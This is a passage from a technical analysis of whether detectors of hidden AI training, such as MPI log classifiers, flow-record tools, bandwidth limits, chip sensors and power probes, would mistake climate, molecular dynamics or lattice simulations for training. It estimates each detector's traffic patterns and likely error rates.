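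When a problem of fixed size is split across more ranks (strong scaling), each rank's messages shrink as 1/P^(2/3), where P is the number of ranks, while its computation shrinks as 1/P. If the simulation sped up in proportion to P, each rank's mean data rate would rise as P^(1/3). With eight times as many ranks, for example, each would send messages a quarter as large eight times as often, doubling its data rate. In practice, fixed delays limit the speedup, as they did for GROMACS near 20,000 atoms per accelerator. To keep that many atoms on each of 16,384 accelerators, a simulation would need about 330 million atoms.

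SCREAM divides the globe only horizontally, so its messages shrink more slowly, as 1/P^(1/2). The software treats each of Frontier's accelerators as two, and each half handles 96 of the grid's 6 × 1,024 × 1,024 elements. With the same fields, levels and number of exchanges as in the earlier example on 6,144 accelerators, a message along a whole edge is about 160 kilobytes instead of 500. At the measured speed, each half sends an estimated 0.3 gigabytes per second, up from 0.2. This is well below Llama 3's 4.4 gigabytes per second, even on most of an exascale machine.

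**Fourier transforms.** Under weak scaling, each rank keeps the same share of the grid, say g bytes, so the whole grid takes G = gP. The slab formula from earlier then gives a message of

G/P² = gP/P² = g/P,

and the pencil formula gives g/√P. A rank still sends almost g bytes per transpose, but divides them among more partners. Under strong scaling the messages shrink faster, because each rank also holds less of the grid.

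Slabs also stop working when there are more ranks than planes in the grid. Going from a 256-point grid on 8 ranks to a 1,024-point grid on 512 keeps g at 16.8 megabytes and reduces each message from 2.1 megabytes to 33 kilobytes. On 4,096 ranks the grid would have 2,048 points a side, so only half the ranks would get a plane. The program has to use pencils instead, which brings the message size back up to 262 kilobytes. An observer who follows a code from small jobs to large ones may therefore see its messages shrink, then suddenly grow.

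For molecular dynamics, this may hardly matter at training scale. Neither the carbon nor the copper simulation included long-range electrical forces, so neither needed these transforms. CRK-HACC does use a large transform to compute gravity. If its grid had 12,600 points a side, with 16 bytes per point, and were split into pencils over 72,000 ranks, each rank would hold 440 megabytes of the grid, so each message would still be about 1.7 megabytes. But the program takes a small number of long time steps. If it took 600 steps in eight days, it would need the transforms only about every 19 minutes, though each rank would then exchange data with some 530 others.

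**Global reductions** stay at a few bytes but take longer as the number of ranks grows. At the 7.6 microseconds per round estimated earlier, an all-reduce takes 76 microseconds on 1,024 ranks and 106 on 16,384. The solver may also need more iterations as the grid grows. For conjugate gradients with no preconditioner on a typical three-dimensional problem, the number of iterations rises with the number of points along a side, which grows as P^(1/3) under weak scaling. A multigrid solver can avoid most of that increase. Under strong scaling, longer waits for reductions also keep the solver from sending its other messages as often as the smaller computation alone would allow.

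By the ring formula, adding copies of the model hardly changes how much gradient data each accelerator sends. A larger model doesn't change that amount much either, because accelerators have limited memory and the operator has to spread the extra weights over more of them.

The mean traffic rate stays the same if the batch grows with the number of accelerators, because each training step takes as long as before. With a fixed batch, eight times as many accelerators would ideally finish a Llama 3 step in 0.8 seconds instead of 6.2. Sending the gradients and weights would then require 24 gigabytes per second, about half the capacity of the network connection. Developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely without wasting data, so the mean rate may rise somewhat in very large runs.

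The table gives estimates of how traffic changes when the number of accelerators grows 16-fold, from 1,024 to 16,384. The halo row uses a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 points with one 8-byte value each, and the transform row uses NERSC's case with 1,000 points a side. For training, a larger problem means a larger batch.

| Traffic | 1,024 accelerators | 16,384, problem 16 times larger | 16,384, same problem |
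|---|---|---|---|
| Halo message | 80 kB | 80 kB | 13 kB |
| Transform message (pencils) | 500 kB | 125 kB | 8 kB |
| Solver all-reduce | 8 bytes in 76 µs | 8 bytes in 106 µs | 8 bytes in 106 µs |
| Gradients and weights per training step | 16.6 GB | 18.8 GB | 18.8 GB |
| One gradient transfer in the ring | 200 MB | 12.6 MB | 12.6 MB |
| Pipeline message | 34 MB | 34 MB | 34 MB |

### Does growth make them more alike?

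In most respects, running on more accelerators makes a simulation's traffic less like that of training. Its messages stay the same size or shrink, while each accelerator in a training run still sends nearly 19 gigabytes of gradients and weights per step. Strong scaling also shortens the simulation's computing time per step, which was already much shorter than in training. A climate model on 30,000 accelerators resembles a training run in its size, duration and steady communication partners, but adding ranks does not make halo exchanges resemble gradient exchanges.

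Training traffic may instead become more like simulation traffic. If the batch stays fixed as a run grows, its steps get shorter and its ring transfers shrink as 1/N. If the Llama 3 configuration grew to 1,024 copies on 131,072 accelerators, each gradient transfer would be 1.57 megabytes, almost exactly the size of a face of the lattice block described earlier. The lattice simulation's mean rate of 18 gigabytes per second is also within the range of such a run. At that size an operator might well choose trees or a ring in several stages, which would change the transfers again. An observer who relied on message size would therefore do worse on the largest training runs than on medium ones. It would be better to add up what each pair of accelerators exchanges over several seconds and look for the cycle of the training step.

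## What existing classifiers would make of a simulation

Few existing detectors use the cycle of the training step in this way. They work from message logs, flow records, byte counters, chip sensors or power meters, and were often designed for another task. None has a reported test on a complete climate, molecular or lattice simulation running on accelerators in several servers, so how they would classify such a job must mostly be inferred from their designs.

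### Message logs

Classifiers identify simulations well from message logs, at least when they were trained on logs from the same code. In *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations* (2012), Whalen, Peisert and Bishop trained classifiers on 1,681 MPI logs from 29 scientific codes, years before large-scale AI training began. They wanted a way to find unauthorised programs, such as password crackers, on government supercomputers.

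Each log entry gives the type of MPI call, the sending and receiving ranks, the number of bytes and the number of repeats. One entry, for example, records 26 sends of 599,136 bytes to rank 1. The classifier assigns each entry to one of the 29 codes. Precision P is the share of entries assigned to a code that really came from it, and recall R is the share of the code's entries that the classifier found. The F1 score combines them:

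F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best classifier, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), averaged 88.3%. A Bayesian network that allowed for connections between the features reached 88.1%, while one that treated them as nearly independent reached 80.7%. Message size, partner and call type are therefore more informative together than separately.

Four of the codes simulate the atmosphere, molecules or lattice fields:

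| Code | Simulates | Ranks | F1, Bayesian network | F1, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVCAM | Atmosphere | 64 | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| NAMD | Molecules | 32–128 | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| PMEMD | Molecules | 64–256 | 80.1% | 77.3% |
| MILC | Lattice fields | 64–1,024 | 92.2% | 94.0% |

NAMD's scores match those of an astrophysics code to the last digit, which may be a misprint. The classifier mostly confused codes that do similar mathematics or share a library. PARATEC, a materials program, was the hardest code to recognise, with a recall of 63.1%. The classifier labelled about a ninth of the missed entries as VASP, another materials program. Whalen and colleagues expect much better results when the goal is only to identify the type of computation. Knowing the type might be enough for an AI inspector.

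The classifier may score lower on new runs. The test seems to have split individual log entries at random, so entries from the same run could appear in both the training and test sets. The classifier also has no category for AI training, so it would label an AI training run as whichever scientific code it most resembled. There might be few log entries to classify, because AI training programs send most of their data through NCCL.

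The paper's plan for detecting anomalies would suit an inspector better. The system would hold a model of every authorised program and flag any job that fits none of them. It would pass a simulation it already had a model of, but it would probably flag a new simulation code just as it would a training run.

Even a familiar code can be hard to match. *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (Whalen, Engle and colleagues, 2012) compares programs by the mix of MPI calls each rank makes. In its example, one rank makes 15 sends, 20 receives and 5 barriers (calls that make ranks wait for one another), and another makes 18, 19 and 4. The test converts these counts to shares of each rank's calls, adds up the shares in order, and finds the largest gap between the two running totals, here 0.064. Chance could explain this gap with about 40 calls per rank, but probably could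 not with 2,000, so the test would then treat the two mixes as different.

When each log has 25,000 calls, the largest gap that chance can explain falls to about 0.015, by the usual formula for this test at the 1% level. A GROMACS accelerator sends about that many messages in one second. Two runs of the same program with slightly different settings could easily differ by more than 0.015, so on long logs the test would tend to classify them as different programs. Both papers also show that NAMD's communication pattern changes with the arrangement of the molecules.

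### Flow records

Jiang and colleagues' program, LLMPrism, uses flow records that switches produce by copying parts of packets to a separate server. It needs no logs from inside the job. The program has run since October 2024 on a commercial platform for training language models, where its designers could reasonably assume that every job is a training run.

One existing method first groups the accelerators that exchange flows, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. On a cluster of 2,880 accelerators, it found 19 jobs, which the engineers confirmed with the users.

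This first part would also group a simulation's accelerators correctly, and the program would then treat the simulation as a training run. Eight simulations could appear as one large job if they shared a set of servers and each used one accelerator in every server. Few operators would choose that layout, since it wastes the fast links inside the servers.

The second part labels each pair of communicating accelerators as pipeline or data-parallel, in three stages:

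1. Divide the pair's flows into training steps, using the longer gaps between steps.
2. Count the different flow sizes in each step. If the most common count is one, label the pair "pipeline", and otherwise "data-parallel".
3. Join the data-parallel pairs into groups, and relabel any pipeline pair within a group as data-parallel.

In five jobs with 1,024 accelerators each, this method labelled every pair correctly from one minute of records. Without the third stage, it labelled 96% of pairs correctly.

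The rule would often label halo exchange "pipeline". Suppose two accelerators hold adjacent blocks of the 32⁴ lattice used earlier and repeatedly send each other faces of 0.8 megabytes. No matter how the first stage divides these flows, every part contains only one size, so the rule labels the pair "pipeline".

For GROMACS, the result depends on where the first stage divides the traffic. A pair along the z axis exchanges 53 kilobytes of coordinates in one direction and 53 kilobytes of forces in the other. The size stays fixed for about 48 milliseconds, until the program reassigns atoms to ranks. If the reassignment causes a pause and the first stage divides the traffic there, each part has one size and the label is again "pipeline". Longer parts would contain several slightly different sizes, so the pair would be labelled "data-parallel".

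Global sums can lead the program to report a believable training layout for a simulation. Suppose a solver runs on 64 accelerators in a 4 × 4 × 4 arrangement, with one accelerator per server and ranks numbered along x, then y, then z. For the sums, each rank swaps data with six others, whose numbers differ from its own by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The partners at distances 1, 4 and 16 are also its neighbours in the halo exchange, so those pairs carry two message sizes. The rule therefore labels them data-parallel, and the third stage joins them into blocks of 2 × 2 × 2. All other pairs carry only one size, so the program would report eight data-parallel groups of eight accelerators, linked by pipelines.

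E3SM's atmosphere would probably give yet another result. If it exchanges one set of fields for the winds and another for moisture, most pairs exchange messages of several sizes, and the third stage would join the whole grid into a single data-parallel group. In a Fourier transform over eight equal slabs, every pair exchanges messages of one size, so each accelerator would appear to have seven pipeline partners.

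All these labels are inferences from the published rule, since Jiang and colleagues report tests only on training jobs. Their program separated two kinds of training traffic with 100% accuracy, but they report no error rate for simulations.

The same records would also support some simple checks. An accelerator in an ordinary pipeline has two pipeline partners, so seven would be suspicious. However, a simulation that divides its space in two directions, with a 2 × 2 block in each server, would pass this check because every accelerator has exactly two partners outside its server. A better check would use the time between exchanges. LLMPrism relies on data-parallel traffic to mark the end of each training step, and a lattice code whose pairs were all classified as "pipeline" would produce no such marker. If an inspector also required large exchanges among data-parallel partners every few seconds,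 most simulations should fail the test.

### Byte counters and bandwidth limits

A much simpler rule uses byte counters and flags any traffic above a limit as possible training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on their two-server cluster, where training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Generating text used about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. They set the limit at 1 megabyte per second and added a second alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour.

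The gap between training and serving finished models is comfortably wide enough to tell them apart, although loading a model onto the servers briefly exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that they did not test other uses of AI accelerators, such as weather simulation.

Almost any simulation that spans several servers would exceed this limit. By the earlier estimates, an accelerator running GROMACS sends 1.0 to 1.3 gigabytes per second over the wider network. A server with four of them would send 4 to 5 gigabytes per second, more than the test's training runs did, and would trigger the hourly alarm within half a second. A server holding a 2 × 2 block of patches from E3SM's atmosphere would send about 0.4 gigabytes per second, and one holding eight lattice blocks would send 88 gigabytes per second.

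Even the global sums could produce too much traffic. When the solver runs on 64 accelerators, each one sends about 0.6 megabytes per second for the tiny all-reduces. If each server has four accelerators and every accelerator takes part in the swaps itself, about 1.7 megabytes per second would leave each server.

If the network enforced the limit instead of only raising an alarm, the GROMACS run would slow down by a factor of 4,000 to 5,000. It would simulate less than 0.2 nanoseconds a day instead of 716.

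The limit would mostly not affect a simulation that fits in one server, but the simulation's output might still cause alarms if it shared the monitored network. For example, a simulation of a million atoms that takes 1 millisecond per step and saves all positions every 10 picoseconds of simulated time would write 12 megabytes every 5 seconds, or 2.4 megabytes per second.

**A limit for whole racks** would leave more room. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data centre into "pods", each about the size of a 72-accelerator rack. Each pod could send and receive at most 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, averaged over a minute. A router would also assign requests to pods at random, which would make it hard for pods to cooperate on training.

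The company has not yet built or tested the design. According to the appendix of calculations, which an AI research tool generated, serving text at full speed needs about 5 to 6 megabytes per second in each pod, and workloads with many images need 30 to 60. Under the design, training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as much accelerator time.

A molecular dynamics simulation could run at full speed inside a rack without exceeding the limit. The halo exchange and any Fourier transforms would stay on the rack's internal links, so a counter at the rack's boundary would not register them. At 20,000 atoms per accelerator, 72 accelerators hold 1.44 million atoms, more than most biomolecular simulations need. At the highest load in the GROMACS tests, they would hold about 104 million.

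Simulations across several racks would not fit under the limit:

| Job across several racks | Sent from each rack | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| E3SM atmosphere | 1.7 GB/s | 14 |
| GROMACS, 1.44 million atoms per accelerator | 10.5 GB/s | 84 |
| GROMACS, 20,000 atoms per accelerator | 29 GB/s | 230 |
| Llama 3 training | Up to 317 GB/s | Up to 2,500 |
| Lattice simulation, blocks of 32⁴ points | 460 GB/s | 3,700 |

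These estimates use the rates per accelerator worked out earlier. They assume each rack handles a compact region of 8 × 9 patches for the atmosphere, 3 × 4 × 6 boxes for GROMACS and 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 blocks for the lattice. The GROMACS row with 1.44 million atoms per accelerator also assumes 10 milliseconds per time step. The Llama 3 figure is an upper bound because some pipeline traffic could stay inside the rack.

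Raising the limit would help the climate model most. At 14 gigabits per second, the model could run at about full speed. But Lucid Computing says the penalty on hidden training falls in proportion as the limit rises, so the 350-fold penalty would shrink to about 25-fold. A lattice simulation needs more bandwidth than the Llama 3 training run, so no limit could allow the simulation at full speed and block the training run.

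Another rule in the proposal matters more for science. Each pod may only answer requests to AI models, so an operator couldn't normally start a simulation there. Scientists would need machines outside the scheme, and an inspector would need some other way to check those machines.

### Chip sensors and power meters

The closest thing to a test on simulations is in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, which describes a classifier that uses nine sensor readings from the accelerators, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Its data came from 867 training runs, 352 runs of finished models and 185 other runs. Of those 185, 65 were scientific programs, such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations, which compute the forces between many particles.

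The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly reported training in 3.06% of cases without it. The paper gives no separate error rate for the scientific programs. If every run contributed equally to the test, 3.06% of the 537 runs without training would be about 16 runs. The error rate for the scientific programs could then be anywhere from zero, if none of those 16 runs were scientific, to 25%, if all of them were.

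These tests also used single servers with at most eight accelerators. The programs never had to wait for data from another server, so a large simulation could produce pauses that the classifier has not seen.

The version of the classifier meant for deployment first classifies work as AI or non-AI, mainly from memory use, power and chip utilization, and only then checks whether AI work is training. An ordinary molecular or lattice simulation would probably be classified as non-AI at the first stage. Simulations that compute forces with a neural network are more likely to be classified as AI, because they do much the same arithmetic as other AI work. They also run a backward pass through the network, and the paper treats the extra energy this uses as one of the most dependable signs of training. The classifier therefore seems most likely to misclassify these simulations, although nobody appears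 to have tested this.

In two other studies, researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their 25 non-AI entries were an idle chip and 24 small operations running in a loop, including Fourier transforms, sums and multiplication by a sparse matrix.

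Simulations consist largely of such operations, so this set is relevant to them. But a real simulation alternates between the operations, and its processors wait for data from their neighbours. The clearest sign of training in these traces was the weight update, a quieter phase that depends mostly on memory speed. Parts of many simulations also depend on memory speed, and the traces don't show whether a simulation's mixture of phases could resemble a training step.

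Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on what the operator had declared, which was an idle chip and two phases of serving a language model. The detector flags anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows containing training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson also recorded some non-AI work, including matrix multiplications, operations limited by memory speed and artificial loads with a regular cycle, but no simulations.

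This method would almost certainly flag an undeclared simulation. The alarm would be correct, since the method checks whether the declaration is complete, but it wouldn't tell the inspector whether the undeclared work was training. A declared simulation would need its own reference recording. When Kimpson left one phase of declared work out of the reference, the detector flagged all of it.

The reverse mistake is worse. The detector learns from one set of recordings and takes its alarm threshold from a second. When only the second set included idle time, the threshold rose so high that the detector raised no alarms and missed every hidden training episode. The same could happen if an inspector added a new simulation to the second set but not the first. The recordings might also need frequent updates, because a code's communication can change with the molecules it simulates.

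Classifiers that use **power readings from a whole data centre** are the most likely to misclassify climate models as training. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that tracks a rise and fall in power that repeats 0.3 to 1.7 times per second, even when the rate drifts. On simulated power data, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of the declared AI work. They warn that other work with a similar cycle, including non-AI programs, would also trigger it.

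The detector covers power swings that repeat every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Molecular dynamics steps are far too short for a power meter to resolve. A climate model's main step can take 0.2 to 4 seconds by the earlier estimates, ocean and atmosphere may exchange data every 0.9 to 1.8 seconds, and a lattice solve may take 1.5 seconds. The estimated Llama 3 step, at 6.2 seconds, is outside the range, although the detector might still pick up parts of it that repeat faster. A climate model could therefore fit the detector's range better than Llama 3, one of the best-documented large training runs. How often a climate model would raise an alarm depends on how much its power swings in each cycle, which nobody seems to have measured for this purpose.

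Several of these studies also tested training disguised as other work, and detection generally fell when the disguise was new to the detector.

### Why not record every message?

A complete record of messages would prevent most of these mistakes. An accelerator running GROMACS sends 25,000 small messages a second, while one training Llama 3 exchanges almost 19 gigabytes of gradients and weights every six seconds. Hardly anyone with both records would confuse them. But such records are difficult to collect, and what they reveal is also a problem.

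The GROMACS run on 1,152 accelerators sends about 29 million messages per second. Keeping one record per message, at an assumed 32 bytes each, would produce 0.9 gigabytes per second, or 80 terabytes a day. Switches handle packets rather than messages, and copying 64 bytes from each 4-kilobyte packet would produce about 20 gigabytes per second for this one job.

An inspector wouldn't need the whole day, though, because ten seconds would usually be long enough to include a training step. The finished records would take up only 9 gigabytes. Taking random samples of that length and processing them next to the switches seems practical, but the samples would still miss traffic that stays inside a server or rack.

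Confidentiality is harder to solve, because message sizes reveal details of the model. Anyone who knows that a micro-batch is one sequence of 8,192 tokens, with 2 bytes per number, can work out the model's width of 16,384 from the 268 megabytes of activations in the Llama 3 example. The communication partners reveal how the developer divided the model. Jiang and colleagues note that customers withhold such settings from the platform's owner for privacy, and their program recovers part of this information from the flow records.

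Simulation traffic also reveals details of what is being simulated. The size of a halo message indicates roughly how many atoms an accelerator holds, and the communication pattern can reflect the arrangement of the molecules. Some of the Berkeley codes needed private data sets, and Whalen and colleagues got the logs for those codes from specialists who were willing to help. A company developing a drug, or a laboratory with classified work, may be less willing to share its logs.

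One compromise would be a device that reads the messages locally and releases only a few results, such as the cycle length and how much data each accelerator exchanges per cycle. Both sides would then have to trust the device. Byte counters avoid much of this problem because they disclose so little, but for the same reason they can't distinguish a simulation from a training run that sends at the same rate.

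### Expected errors

In this table, an error means that a detector labels a simulation as training or that a limit blocks a simulation as if it were training. Whalen and colleagues measured the F1 scores. The other entries are inferences from each detector's design and the traffic estimates.

| Detector | Feature used | Climate | Molecular dynamics | Lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI logs, Whalen and colleagues | Call type, size and partner | No training label; F1 92–96% for the known code | No training label; F1 77–94% for known codes | No training label; F1 92–94% for the known code |
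| Flow records, Jiang and colleagues | Number of flow sizes per pair | High: probably "data-parallel" | High: "pipeline" or "data-parallel" | High: mostly "pipeline" |
| Limit between servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Bytes per second | Near certain across servers | Near certain across servers, low within one | Near certain across servers |
| Limit between racks, Lucid Computing | Bytes per minute | 14 times too much traffic across racks | 84–230 times too much across racks, none within one | 3,700 times too much across racks |
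| Chip sensors, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Power, memory and activity | Unknown, probably low | Low, but higher with neural-network forces | Probably low |
| Current probe, Gargiulo and Kulp | Frequencies in the current | Unknown | Probably low, but higher with neural-network forces | Probably low |
| Current probe, Kimpson | Difference from declared work | Alarm unless declared and recorded | Alarm unless declared and recorded | Alarm unless declared and recorded |
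| Data-centre power, Kimpson and colleagues | Cycle of 0.6–3.3 seconds | Possibly high | Low, unless output causes a regular pause | Moderate, if solves take 1–3 seconds |
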